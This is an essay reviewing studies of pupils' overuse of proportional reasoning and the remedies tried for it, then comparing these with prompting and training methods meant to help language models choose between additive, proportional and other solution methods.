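Pupils usually benefit from learning to draw the problems they have to solve. *When Can Making a Drawing Hinder Problem Solving?* (Krawitz and Schukajlow, 2020) cites an analysis of many experiments in which training pupils to draw worked better than training them in other strategies. Problems about enlarged figures are an exception. In a Flemish experiment, pupils aged 13 to 16 who had to draw a scaled copy of a given figure solved 23% of the non-proportional problems, while those who did not have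 to draw solved 44%.

Krawitz and Schukajlow repeated this experiment with 198 German pupils in grades 9 to 11. In one problem, square C has an area of 1,440 cm² and sides 12 times as long as those of square D. Pupils must find the area of D. The right answer is 1,440 / 12² = 10 cm², but a pupil who reasons by proportion divides by 12 and gets 120 cm².

| Instruction | Right answers (%) | Proportional errors (%) |
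|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| Draw the scaled figure | 28.6 | 43.5 |
| Draw it and highlight its area | 27.5 | 35.0 |

Krawitz and Schukajlow suggest that the drawings directed attention to the wrong quantity. People draw a square as four lines, and the lines do grow in proportion. A pupil who has drawn sides three times as long may assume that the area is also three times as large. Highlighting the area was meant to prevent this, but it did not significantly reduce proportional errors compared with drawing alone, and it did not increase the number of right answers. Pupils may have seen that the area mattered without knowing how to calculate it.

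The researchers also gave smaller factors, between 3 and 5, to some of the pupils who drew, because smaller factors make the difference in area easier to see. These pupils did not do significantly better than those with factors of 11 to 13. But they felt more confident, rating their own performance at 3.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.32.

Drawing is not harmful in itself. In the group without instructions, 19 of the 41 pupils drew at least one figure on their own, and they solved slightly more problems than the others (50.0% against 45.5%). They may have drawn only when it was useful. What a drawing emphasises probably matters too. In another study, two arrows showing the directions of an enlargement helped secondary school pupils see that the area grows quadratically.

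### Taking away the tempting answer

Vlahović-Štetić, Pavlin-Bernardić and Rajter (2010), in *Illusion of linearity in geometry*, found that pupils did better on non-proportional multiple-choice problems when the proportional answer was not among the options. They tested 112 pupils, some aged 15 or 16 and others 18 or 19, and every problem had five options.

Guessing could produce part of this effect. If 80% of pupils would have chosen the proportional answer, and all of them guess among five other options when it is missing, a fifth of them will pick the right one. The success rate then rises by 16 percentage points without any pupil understanding the problem better. Guessing should help the younger pupils most, since they made more errors, but Pavlin-Bernardić and Mateša report that the older pupils benefited more. At least some of the older pupils therefore seem to have reconsidered the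 problem when their answer was not in the list.

Lapaine (2010), in *Illusion of linearity in multiple choice problems*, found the same effect and also asked pupils how certain they were. Those who could not choose the proportional answer were less certain of their wrong answers, so they had probably noticed a conflict even when they failed to resolve it. Pupils also did better when figures grew or shrank by a factor of 2, 3 or 4 than by 200, 300 or 400. That contrast is far greater than the one Krawitz and Schukajlow used, which may be why only Lapaine found a benefit from small factors.

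Leaving the tempting answer out of a multiple-choice test works much like feedback, because a pupil who calculates 24 hours and finds no 24 among the options knows that something is wrong. Pupils don't get this hint outside such a test. A test can avoid giving it by including the option "none of the answers", as *Metacognitive Feelings, Conflict Detection and Illusion of Linearity* did with 113 pupils in Zagreb.

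Pupils do not always respond to a hint of this kind. In *Behind the scenes of pseudo-proportionality*, pupils in grades 9 and 10 solved several geometry problems and then had to pick the only one that fitted a given answer. Superficial reasoning led to that answer on every problem, so having to pick just one should have raised doubts. But the pupils chose in line with their earlier solutions.

### A floor with real tiles

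Pupils may know more about area than they show on paper, because written word problems trigger a habit of calculating without thinking. Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2005) tested this idea in *Students' Overreliance on Linearity*. They first asked 93 sixth graders how long it takes to paint a square ceiling with sides of 6 m if one with sides of 3 m takes 15 minutes. The answer is 60 minutes, but 72 pupils reasoned by proportion, and most of them answered 30. Only these 72 continued in the study.

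Two days later, each pupil solved a new problem alone with an interviewer. In a dollhouse room, 4 tiles cover a square floor with sides of 12 cm. How many of the same tiles cover a square floor with sides of 36 cm? The correct answer is 36, but treating the number of tiles as proportional to the side length gives 12.

The researchers formed three groups of 24 pupils with similar school mathematics results. One group read the problem as text, and another read the same text with a drawing of both floors. In the third group, the interviewer brought the two floors and four tiles. These pupils measured the floors, covered the small one, and then fetched exactly as many tiles as they thought the large one needed.

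One or two days after the interview, all 72 pupils took another written test. It included the problem about a farmer fertilising a square field. This time the sides double from 200 m to 400 m, so the time needed rises from 8 hours to 32.

| Form of the tiling problem | Right answers (of 24) | Proportional errors (of 24) | Average time for a right answer | Average time for a proportional error | Right on the later written problem (of 24) |
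|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 21 | 120 s | 50 s | 2 |
| Text and drawing | 16 | 8 | 139 s | 61 s | 1 |
| Real tiles | 20 | 2 | 76 s | 29 s | 3 |

The real floors and tiles nearly eliminated the error during the interview. The pupils who read the text hardly improved, so chance and repetition can't explain the gain. The drawing also helped much more than drawings had in classroom tests, where most pupils ignored them. The researchers suspect pupils felt more obliged to use a drawing with an interviewer beside them.

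The solution times suggest that pupils found the answer in different ways. Those who succeeded with the drawing often turned to it late and remained unsure. One girl, whom the researchers call Deborah, took more than three minutes. She went from 12 tiles to 9, then drew nine small floors inside the large one and got 36. Even then she thought it "could be a tricky question". Marlies, who had the real floors, laid the small one on the large one several times, answered after 34 seconds and was certain. Three pupils in her group saw the answer almost at once, without moving anything.

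Nearly all of this improvement disappeared when the pupils met the written problem about the field. Of the 20 who had succeeded with tiles, 2 solved it and 17 reasoned by proportion. All 16 who had succeeded with the drawing reasoned by proportion again. The form of the tiling problem a pupil had received made almost no difference to how they did on the field problem.

Laursen describes the same pattern in longer teaching sequences. Lessons in which pupils modelled concrete situations with ropes, strings and measuring sticks produced the best results, but pupils carried little of what they learned over to later work on paper.

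The study can't establish which part of the task with tiles made the difference. Van Dooren and colleagues emphasise that it was a meaningful, practical task instead of a school exercise. But pupils with real floors could also measure area by fitting one floor into the other, which was harder to do with the drawing. The researchers also did not ask anyone to tile a floor again, so the pupils may have remembered what they had learned about floors but not connected it with a farmer's field.

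### Sorting problems before solving them

If the habit of calculating at once causes many of the errors, it might help to give pupils a task that requires no calculation. Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2008), in *Just answering... or thinking?*, gave 75 sixth graders nine word problems on cards. Three problems were proportional, three additive and three constant. Pupils were asked to put problems that belonged together into envelopes and write on each envelope what its problems had in common. They did not have to solve the problems, and nobody told them how many groups to make or whether their groups were right.

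Pupils who sort problems by topic will make mistakes. In one problem, 4 roses cost 16 euros and pupils must find the price of 20. In another, 6 tulips bloom after 24 weeks and pupils must say when 18 tulips bloom. Both are about flowers, but the price is proportional to the number of roses, while 18 tulips bloom after the same 24 weeks as 6.

All the pupils also solved nine similar problems. About half of them did the sorting task first, and the others started with the problems. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind per pupil.

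| Answers | Solved first | Sorted first |
|---|---|---|
| Right, proportional problems (of 3) | 2.61 | 2.76 |
| Right, additive problems (of 3) | 0.65 | 1.11 |
| Right, constant problems (of 3) | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Proportional errors on the other problems (of 6) | 4.16 | 3.56 |
| Other errors on those problems (of 6) | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Pupils who had sorted first solved 2.11 of the six non-proportional problems on average, compared with 0.89 for those who had not. Unlike the feedback in Zagreb, sorting did not make pupils worse at proportional problems. This is a good result for a short task without instruction, though these pupils still made the proportional error on more than half of the non-proportional problems.

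Only about half of the improvement came from fewer proportional errors. The rest came from fewer errors of other kinds, so sorting may have made pupils more careful in general as well as more alert to the different structures. A third group that only read the nine cards before solving would have helped to separate these effects. The pupils did both tasks one right after the other, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

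On average, the envelope in which a pupil put the most proportional problems held 2.4 of the three, and about two problems that did not belong there. Still, many pupils made separate groups for additive and constant problems, which they would probably have solved by proportion. When explaining their groups, at most 7 of the 75 pupils clearly described the relation shared by the problems of any given type. Others wrote that the problems were about plants or contained the same word.

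Solving first also made pupils worse at the later sorting, apparently because they found it harder to compare the problems after calculating.

### Ten lessons on enlarged figures

*Remedying secondary school students' illusion of linearity* (Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues, 2004) describes a much more intensive attempt, in which eighth graders had ten lessons designed to change how they thought about enlargement. *Can Remedying Induce Conceptual Change in Students' Misconception of Linearity?* (Risma, 2014) adds that the lessons took two weeks, and that 18 pupils attended them while 17 in a control class did not.

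The lessons began with what it means for two figures to have the same shape. They then covered lengths, which grow in proportion, and how perimeter, area and volume grow. The last three lessons were a project about the life and work of gnomes. Krawitz and Schukajlow add that the lessons confronted pupils with contradictions in their own ideas, used several ways of representing a problem, and encouraged them to monitor their thinking.

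After the lessons, proportional errors on non-proportional problems fell sharply. Pavlin-Bernardić and Mateša report that the improvement lasted for several months, although it was smaller than the researchers had hoped. The task with tiles, by contrast, had almost no effect a day or two later.

The lessons worked better for some pupils than for others. Some kept using proportion for every type of problem. Others began using non-proportional methods on proportional problems, and the class as a whole solved fewer of these problems correctly than before. A pupil who over-corrects might conclude that a field with sides three times as long needs nine times as much fence. Van Dooren and colleagues acknowledge that pupils who broke the old habit did not always deeply understand when each relation applies.

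Risma argues that two weeks were too short. Pupils come to trust proportion over years, so a quick series of lessons is unlikely to undo that trust. In Risma's view, the lessons replaced one rule with another, when pupils needed to learn how the two rules coexist. Risma also objects that pupils had no chance to debate the problems among themselves. According to Pavlin-Bernardić and Mateša, the original researchers likewise concluded that such teaching should last longer.

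The gains lasted for months, which counts against Risma's description of them as "fragile and unstable". The over-correction fits Risma's argument better, but it doesn't show that a lack of time was the cause. The lessons emphasized a new idea, that area and volume grow faster than length, and pupils may have taken it as the method their teacher now wanted. More lessons with the same emphasis could strengthen that impression. Mixing the two kinds of problem, so that pupils have to decide each time which relation applies, seems a more direct remedy than more weeks of lessons.

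Risma also passes on other researchers' recommendations for ordinary lessons rather than a special course. They recommend that textbooks avoid sets of problems that pupils can solve by superficial methods, that some problems include unnecessary numbers, and that teachers accept estimates and comments as answers. With these changes, the shortcut would no longer always work, but Risma presents no test of them.

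### Five months of different points of view

A French programme lasted much longer and involved many more pupils. In *Enhancing Cognitive Flexibility Through a Training Based on Multiple Categorization*, Scheibling-Sève, Gvozdic and colleagues (2022) tested 588 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils from 28 classes before and after the programme. About half had 12 one-hour lessons over five months as part of their normal mathematics teaching. The others studied the same topics in the usual way.

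The lessons taught pupils to describe one situation from several points of view. For example, if Jena has 15 marbles and Mateo has 5, Jena has three times as many as Mateo, and Mateo has a third as many as Jena. Early lessons contrasted "three more" with "three times more". In later lessons, pupils solved the same proportional problem by up to four methods and compared the methods.

At the end of the school year, pupils in the programme scored higher overall than pupils who had ordinary lessons. Fourth graders in the programme did about as well as fifth graders with ordinary lessons. On problems that require telling additive from multiplicative relations, pupils in the programme earned 72% of the points and the others 58%, though the two groups had started with almost equal scores on these problems. On proportion problems, pupils in the programme earned 28% and the others 14%, so even after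 the programme most of these problems were too hard for most pupils.

The size of the study makes a chance result unlikely, but there are other reasons for caution. The first author taught at least half of the lessons in every experimental class, and a researcher who believes in a method may teach it unusually well. Pupils took the final test in the last month of the school year and were not tested again, so we don't know whether they kept what they had learned.

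The programme was also not mainly aimed at overuse of proportionality. Several lessons tried to correct the opposite mistake, in which pupils keep the difference constant when they should keep the ratio constant. The better scores on telling the two relations apart are encouraging, but the test did not show whether pupils would still answer 90 to the track problem. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to answer this question.

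### Better answers and better understanding

The 20 pupils who fetched the right number of tiles could clearly reason about area, yet 18 of them failed the problem about the farmer's field a day or two later. They still had the ability but lacked what Perkins, Jay and Tishman call sensitivity, which here means recognizing an occasion to use it. More practice in calculating areas would not have taught them to do this, and a test with tiles would not have shown that they couldn't.

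Pupils who over-correct have a different gap, because they know that proportion can fail and may know the right formula for area, but can't tell which problems need it. Pupils who have learned to tell the problems apart should improve on area without getting worse on perimeter, unlike the pupils who received feedback in Zagreb.

Requiring a good explanation as well would be too strict, because many sixth graders put problems with the same structure into one envelope and then wrote something superficial on it. A pupil who separates the roses from the tulips has noticed a real difference, even if they can't describe it.

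A convincing test of understanding would be given weeks after the help ended, without drawings, materials or reminders. It would use unfamiliar stories and include proportional and non-proportional problems that look alike. The ten-lesson experiment came closest, since its pupils took a delayed test with both kinds of problem, so its mixed result is more informative than the 20 right answers out of 24 with real tiles.

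## Whether the same remedies work on language models

An instruction in a language model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers, is like a hint given to a pupil just before a test. Training, which makes lasting changes to the model's adjustable values, is like a series of lessons. A pupil may remember either a hint or a lesson the next day, but an instruction in a prompt leaves the model's values unchanged and affects only the conversation it belongs to.

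Forgetting matters less for models than it did for the pupils who laid tiles, because a developer can put the same instruction at the start of every conversation. Over-correction matters just as much, because an instruction that makes a model treat ordinary problems as suspect will do so every time. Feedback similarly made pupils in Zagreb worse at perimeter. A remedy has to raise the rate at which a model uses the special method where it is needed (p_A) by more than it raises the rate at which the model uses it where it is not needed (p_R).

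### Instructions to reason more carefully

Li and colleagues judged prompts in this way with CORE-100, their hundred closely matched pairs about everyday errands. Before each question, they placed one of three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, or break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. Four models answered both versions of every scenario seven times with each instruction. The researchers registered these twelve comparisons in advance so they could not pick the favourable ones afterwards.

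In a fourth instruction, the researchers asked the model to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. They kept this instruction apart from the twelve because it nearly reveals what the test measures. The table shows how much each instruction changed selectivity.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break goal into steps | Imagine something absent |
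|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Six of the twelve registered changes are negative, and only one, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1, counts as a reliable improvement. The researchers set a stricter standard for reliability than the usual 5% level because twelve independent tests at that level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), even if none of the instructions had any effect. R1's gain came from breaking the goal into steps, which improved both measures, raising p_A by 0.033 and lowering p_R by 0.009. But the gain is small, and R1 was already one of the most selective models.

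Results from GPT-OSS-120B show why such instructions may achieve so little. The model often missed requirements, but it usually chose correctly when an added clause stated them. Asking it to list the requirements itself did not raise its p_A, and asking it to break the goal into steps lowered p_A by 0.054. A general instruction to look for missing facts did not make it produce the fact it needed.

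The instruction to imagine something absent did the most harm, raising R1's over-correction from 12% of answers to about 43%, while p_A fell by only 0.003. A test containing only problems with a real requirement would have shown no harm. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 over-corrected slightly less often, though that change could be due to chance, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

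The instruction to list conditions had looked much better on HOB, the researchers' earlier and less closely matched benchmark, where it raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. The instruction was meant to help the model notice requirements, but on prompts that had one, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from prompts without a requirement, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

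GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of HOB prompt, by 10.6 points on those with a requirement and 12.1 points on those without, yet its selectivity on CORE-100 fell. One-sided scoring cannot explain this disagreement, since the model improved on both kinds. HOB let models answer in free text and counted a prompt as correct only if the model got it right all ten times, so the instruction may have made GPT-5.4's answers more consistent. Li and colleagues do not attribute the difference to any single factor. Their experiment is good evidence against these particular instructions on forced choices, but weaker evidence about prompting in general.

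### A template that worked in a short prompt

Two small studies of the car wash problem found a much larger effect. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and varied the text before the question. One addition was STAR, a template from job interview training that has the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

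| Text before the question | Right answers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| The role and the template | 17 |
| The role, the template and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

Jo attributes the effect to the line about the task. This line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers with the template alone, and about the person in the three wrong ones. That fits the explanation, but a model that had already taken the car into account would also mention it in this line. Changing the line partway through an answer and letting the model continue would show whether the line affects the recommendation.

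The facts about the car helped much less than the template, and Jo concludes that how a model processes information matters more than how much it has. This seems to conflict with CORE-100, where an added clause helped GPT-OSS-120B and instructions about how to reason did not. But the two studies added different kinds of information. Jo told the model that the car was parked in the driveway, and the model still had to infer that the car needed to be somewhere else. The clause in CORE-100 stated the obstacle itself, such as the weight of the couch.

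After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without any template, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. The question nearly gives away the answer, like the later hints in the Flemish interviews, so these corrections show that the model had the relevant knowledge but not that it would use that knowledge unprompted.

In the follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested whether the template would still work inside the prompt of a real product, InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews. That prompt has more than 60 lines, compared with about ten in the original test. With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts of a check on the main experiment. With the long one, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

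According to Jo, the long prompt makes the model answer before it reasons. The prompt tells the model to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to 30–60 words. A language model writes from left to right, so later reasoning cannot change an answer it has already written. In one reply from a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, worked through the template, noted that the car had to reach the destination, and ended by recommending driving.

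This accounts for that reply better than for the main results. In the 20 attempts that all failed, no reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had completed the template after answering, at least some replies should have mentioned it. The model may have skipped the template under the word limit. The long prompt also had the model play a job candidate, so the experiment changed the length, the role, the word limit and the order of the answer together. It shows that the template failed in this prompt, but not that complexity was the reason.

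The failure resembles that of the 20 pupils who fetched the right number of tiles, only two of whom then solved the written problem about a field. In both cases, success with help in one setting did not predict success in another. But the pupils no longer had the tiles, whereas the model still had the template. The model was more like a pupil who has a list of steps on the desk but whose teacher asks for the answer first.

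Neither study included a question where the right answer was to walk, such as one about buying a gift card at the car wash, so a model that had only learned from the template to say "drive" would also have scored 100%. Both studies used a single question and models from one company, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

### More time to think

Many current models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes a draft for itself before it gives its answer. This puts the reasoning first, the order that InterviewMate's prompt seems to have disrupted. (Jo's settings turned the mode off for Claude Sonnet 4.6.)

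*DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), a paper on AI agents for engineers, illustrates the thinking mode with a problem similar to the towels problem. One T-shirt takes 5 hours to dry, and the question is how long 3 T-shirts take. In the illustration, the model answers 15 hours without thinking. With thinking, it starts with the same multiplication, then considers that people usually hang up their laundry all at once, and answers 5 hours. The example shows a successful correction, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

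A test would also need a problem in which multiplying is right. If one T-shirt takes 5 minutes to iron, one person with one iron needs 15 minutes for three. A model that used its thinking time to work out how drying differs from ironing would get both problems right, but one that had only become less likely to multiply might answer 5 minutes to the ironing problem.

The same test would work with the track pair. Suppose that with little thinking time, a model adds on 60% of attempts at the additive version and 5% of attempts at the proportional one, so its selectivity is 0.55. With more time, it adds on 95% of attempts at the additive version. If it still adds on 5% of attempts at the proportional version, its selectivity has risen to 0.90. If that 5% has risen to 40%, its selectivity is still 0.55, and the extra time has only made adding more common on both versions.

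Li and colleagues did not vary thinking time on CORE-100, but their results for DeepSeek R1 show that errors can remain after long reasoning. R1 always writes out its reasoning before it answers. It still missed 15% of the requirements that something be present, such as the car at the car wash, and it chose the cautious action in 12% of its answers when no requirement applied.

Reasoning models seem to be better at detecting flawed problems. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 71% of the original problems and scored 0.218 on the flawed versions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built from the same base model by training it on long written reasoning, solved 88% and scored 0.630. However, the two models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning for longer.

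Models can also waste extra time. Ma and colleagues counted phrases such as "rethink" and "I misunderstood", and found that reasoning models used them far more often on flawed problems than on the originals. General-purpose and mathematical models showed no such increase. The reasoning models' replies also became more repetitive. In one example, about a salary that did not cover the planned spending, a model wrote over 14,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of attempted corrections without identifying the problem as nonsensical. The flaw clearly affected the reply, much as a missing answer option made pupils less certain.

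### Rewording the problem

Flemish pupils solved more problems about enlarged figures when researchers replaced the missing-value form with a comparison. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, reworded math problems for five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They matched each question a model had answered wrongly with a grammatically similar one it had answered correctly. Another model then rewrote the failed question to resemble its match while keeping the meaning.

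These are the results in percent on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Share of wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0 | 35.7 | 15 |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8 | 46.0 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.7 | 22 |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4 | 83.3 | 32 |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5 | 88.9 | 28 |

Gains from rewording on three other collections ranged from 0.5 to 15.5 percentage points. The weaker models generally gained more points, but they also had more errors to correct. On GSM8K, the two strongest models corrected the largest share of their errors. This makes sense if rewording helps only where a model already has the necessary skill.

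Williamson and colleagues reworded only the questions a model had got wrong, so its score could not fall. Suppose that rewording turns 20% of wrong answers into right ones and 10% of right answers into wrong ones. A model that starts at 75% would gain 5 points from the first effect and lose 7.5 from the second. They would report a gain of 5 points, although rewording every question would lower the score to 72.5%. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. The researchers propose choosing questions by their grammatical complexity instead, but they did not test this.

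Their evidence that complexity causes the errors is also weak. On GSM8K, questions that a model got wrong had higher complexity scores than those it got right, for example 28.1 against 23.5 for LLaMA-8B. The researchers describe the score as independent of length, but one of the three terms in their formula is the number of nouns, verbs, names and numbers in the question, which grows with length. Longer word problems also usually need more steps.

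Rewording poses a further difficulty for overuse of proportionality because it makes a problem look more like the ones the model already solves, and that resemblance misleads solvers in the track problem. Rewriting an unusual additive problem as "when this, then that; when this, then how much?" could add a cue for proportion. A rewrite that spelled out the constant lead would probably help, but then the rewriting model would have done the reasoning.

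### Naming the structure first

Pupils who sorted word problems before solving any did better on the non-proportional ones and no worse on the proportional ones, so sorting is one of the more promising remedies to try on models. The training method AbstRaL is somewhat similar because it requires the model to write a problem's general form before calculating.

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, first replace the numbers in a problem with symbols. The model under training then writes a solution in those symbols, and an equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates the result. For the track problem, with in0 = 5, in1 = 15 and in2 = 30, a correct solution would be:

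in1 − in0 = out0; in2 + out0 = out1

Replacing the numbers with placeholders such as in0 and in1 removes one cue completely, because the text no longer shows whether their ratio is a whole number. The other cues remain, because the problem still has three known quantities and one unknown.

The model first learns from worked examples. It then practises by reinforcement learning, with one reward for reaching the correct answer and another for writing a solution close to the expected one. The second reward is

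r = r_max × (1 − d / L),

where d is the number of symbols that would have to change and L is the length of the longer solution. This formula has an awkward consequence for problems like the track one. The proportional solution, in1 / in0 = out0; in2 × out0 = out1, differs from the correct one in only two of eleven symbols, so it would earn 1 − 2/11, or 82%, of the full reward for closeness. Only the reward for a correct answer separates the two methods clearly.

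Gao and colleagues report that the training almost eliminated the drop in accuracy that models of up to 8 billion parameters had shown when the numbers in school math problems changed. It also made the models less easily distracted by irrelevant facts and improved their results on some tests outside school math. These gains in consistency are useful, but changing a number or adding an irrelevant fact does not change which method is right, so these tests do not show whether the models would switch methods when the relation between the quantities changes.

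A direct experiment would use many pairs like the track pair, with new stories, and compare three conditions. In the first, the model solves each problem immediately. In the second, it first states how the quantities are related. In the third, it first writes something equally long but unhelpful, such as a copy of the names and numbers, because any extra writing might improve the answer. If naming the relation helps, p_A should rise more in the second condition than in the third, without a similar rise in p_R.

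The researchers should not offer a list of relations to choose from, because the words "additive" and "constant" would reveal that the problem may not be proportional. The pupils had no such list and made up their own groups. Recording the stated relation separately from the answer would also be useful, because a model can get an intermediate step right and then not use it, as Jev did with its predictions.

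### Training on altered problems

Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for responding that a problem cannot be solved. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) provides evidence that this incentive affects what models learn. After ordinary reinforcement learning on competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

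The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had produced by removing or changing a fact. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers begin with 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that fact, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, and the erased number would be 37. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained on the mixture replied that it did not know.

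The next table compares the two kinds of training, with the result of ordinary training first in each cell. All figures are percentages.

| Model | "I don't know", unanswerable word problems | "I don't know", unanswerable factual questions | Right answers, GSM8K | Right answers, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
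| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

On word problems, three of the four models learned to tell unanswerable problems from ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-7B replied "I don't know" to 81% of the unanswerable problems and to at most 12% of the ordinary ones, which was its total error rate on GSM8K. People wrote the unanswerable word problems in this test, so the model was not just recognising o3-mini's style.

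The test of factual questions contained only unanswerable ones, so its results are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. Song and colleagues take the results as a sign that the models had not learned a superficial rule, but a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. Without answerable questions for comparison, the scores of 94% and 99% could reflect good judgement, over-correction or some of each.

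Training on unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on ordinary problems modestly on GSM8K and more on the harder problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The smallest model lost 10 points on the AMC test, which is four of its 40 problems, and hardly learned to recognise unanswerable word problems. Accuracy generally fell further as the share of unanswerable problems rose. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% on ordinary problems when half of its training problems were unanswerable, compared with 55% when none were.

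Some of the harm may come from mistakes in the training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that about 13% were faulty, for example because the problem still had an answer. Rewarding a model for giving up on a solvable problem directly teaches it to over-correct. Every question invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, so the study does not show what the models would do without that invitation.

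Ma and colleagues trained two models on worked replies that point out the flaw in a problem, then tested them on other problems from the same collection. Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed problems rose from 41.1% to 49.0%, while its accuracy on the originals fell by 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 34.9% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on the originals fell by 3.4 points. The phrase "with criticism" had raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 23 points on a larger set of these problems, so for this model an instruction did more than training to bring out an ability it apparently already had.

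Other training uses problems that share a solution method and differ only in their details. *LPDS* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on variations of school problems that kept the same logic. Training on variations of any difficulty improved the model's overall accuracy on such variations, and harder ones gave more consistent gains than easier ones. After training on variations of medium difficulty, the model solved 86% of the medium test problems and 53% of the hardest. As with AbstRaL, this is evidence of consistency when irrelevant details change.

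Such training could even make a model worse at noticing relevant changes. Huang and colleagues found that a worked solution can mislead models when a small edit to the problem calls for a new method. They expect simple training on a narrow range of problems to have a similar effect, but they did not test this. A model that practises the same method on thousands of reworded problems is much like a pupil whose textbook contains only proportional problems.

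None of these four training experiments used pairs in which both versions have a numerical answer but need different methods. Unanswerable problems teach a model when not to give an answer, whereas the track problem requires a different calculation. Training that more closely resembled good lessons would mix additive and proportional versions of the same stories, so that neither method was right more often than the other. The test should use relations absent from the training, such as drying and ironing, or the area and perimeter of an enlarged figure. A model would do no better on these if it had learned only to add after "equally fast". If it had instead learned to avoid proportional reasoning, it would improve on drying and area but do worse on ironing and perimeter, as the pupils in Zagreb did after feedback.
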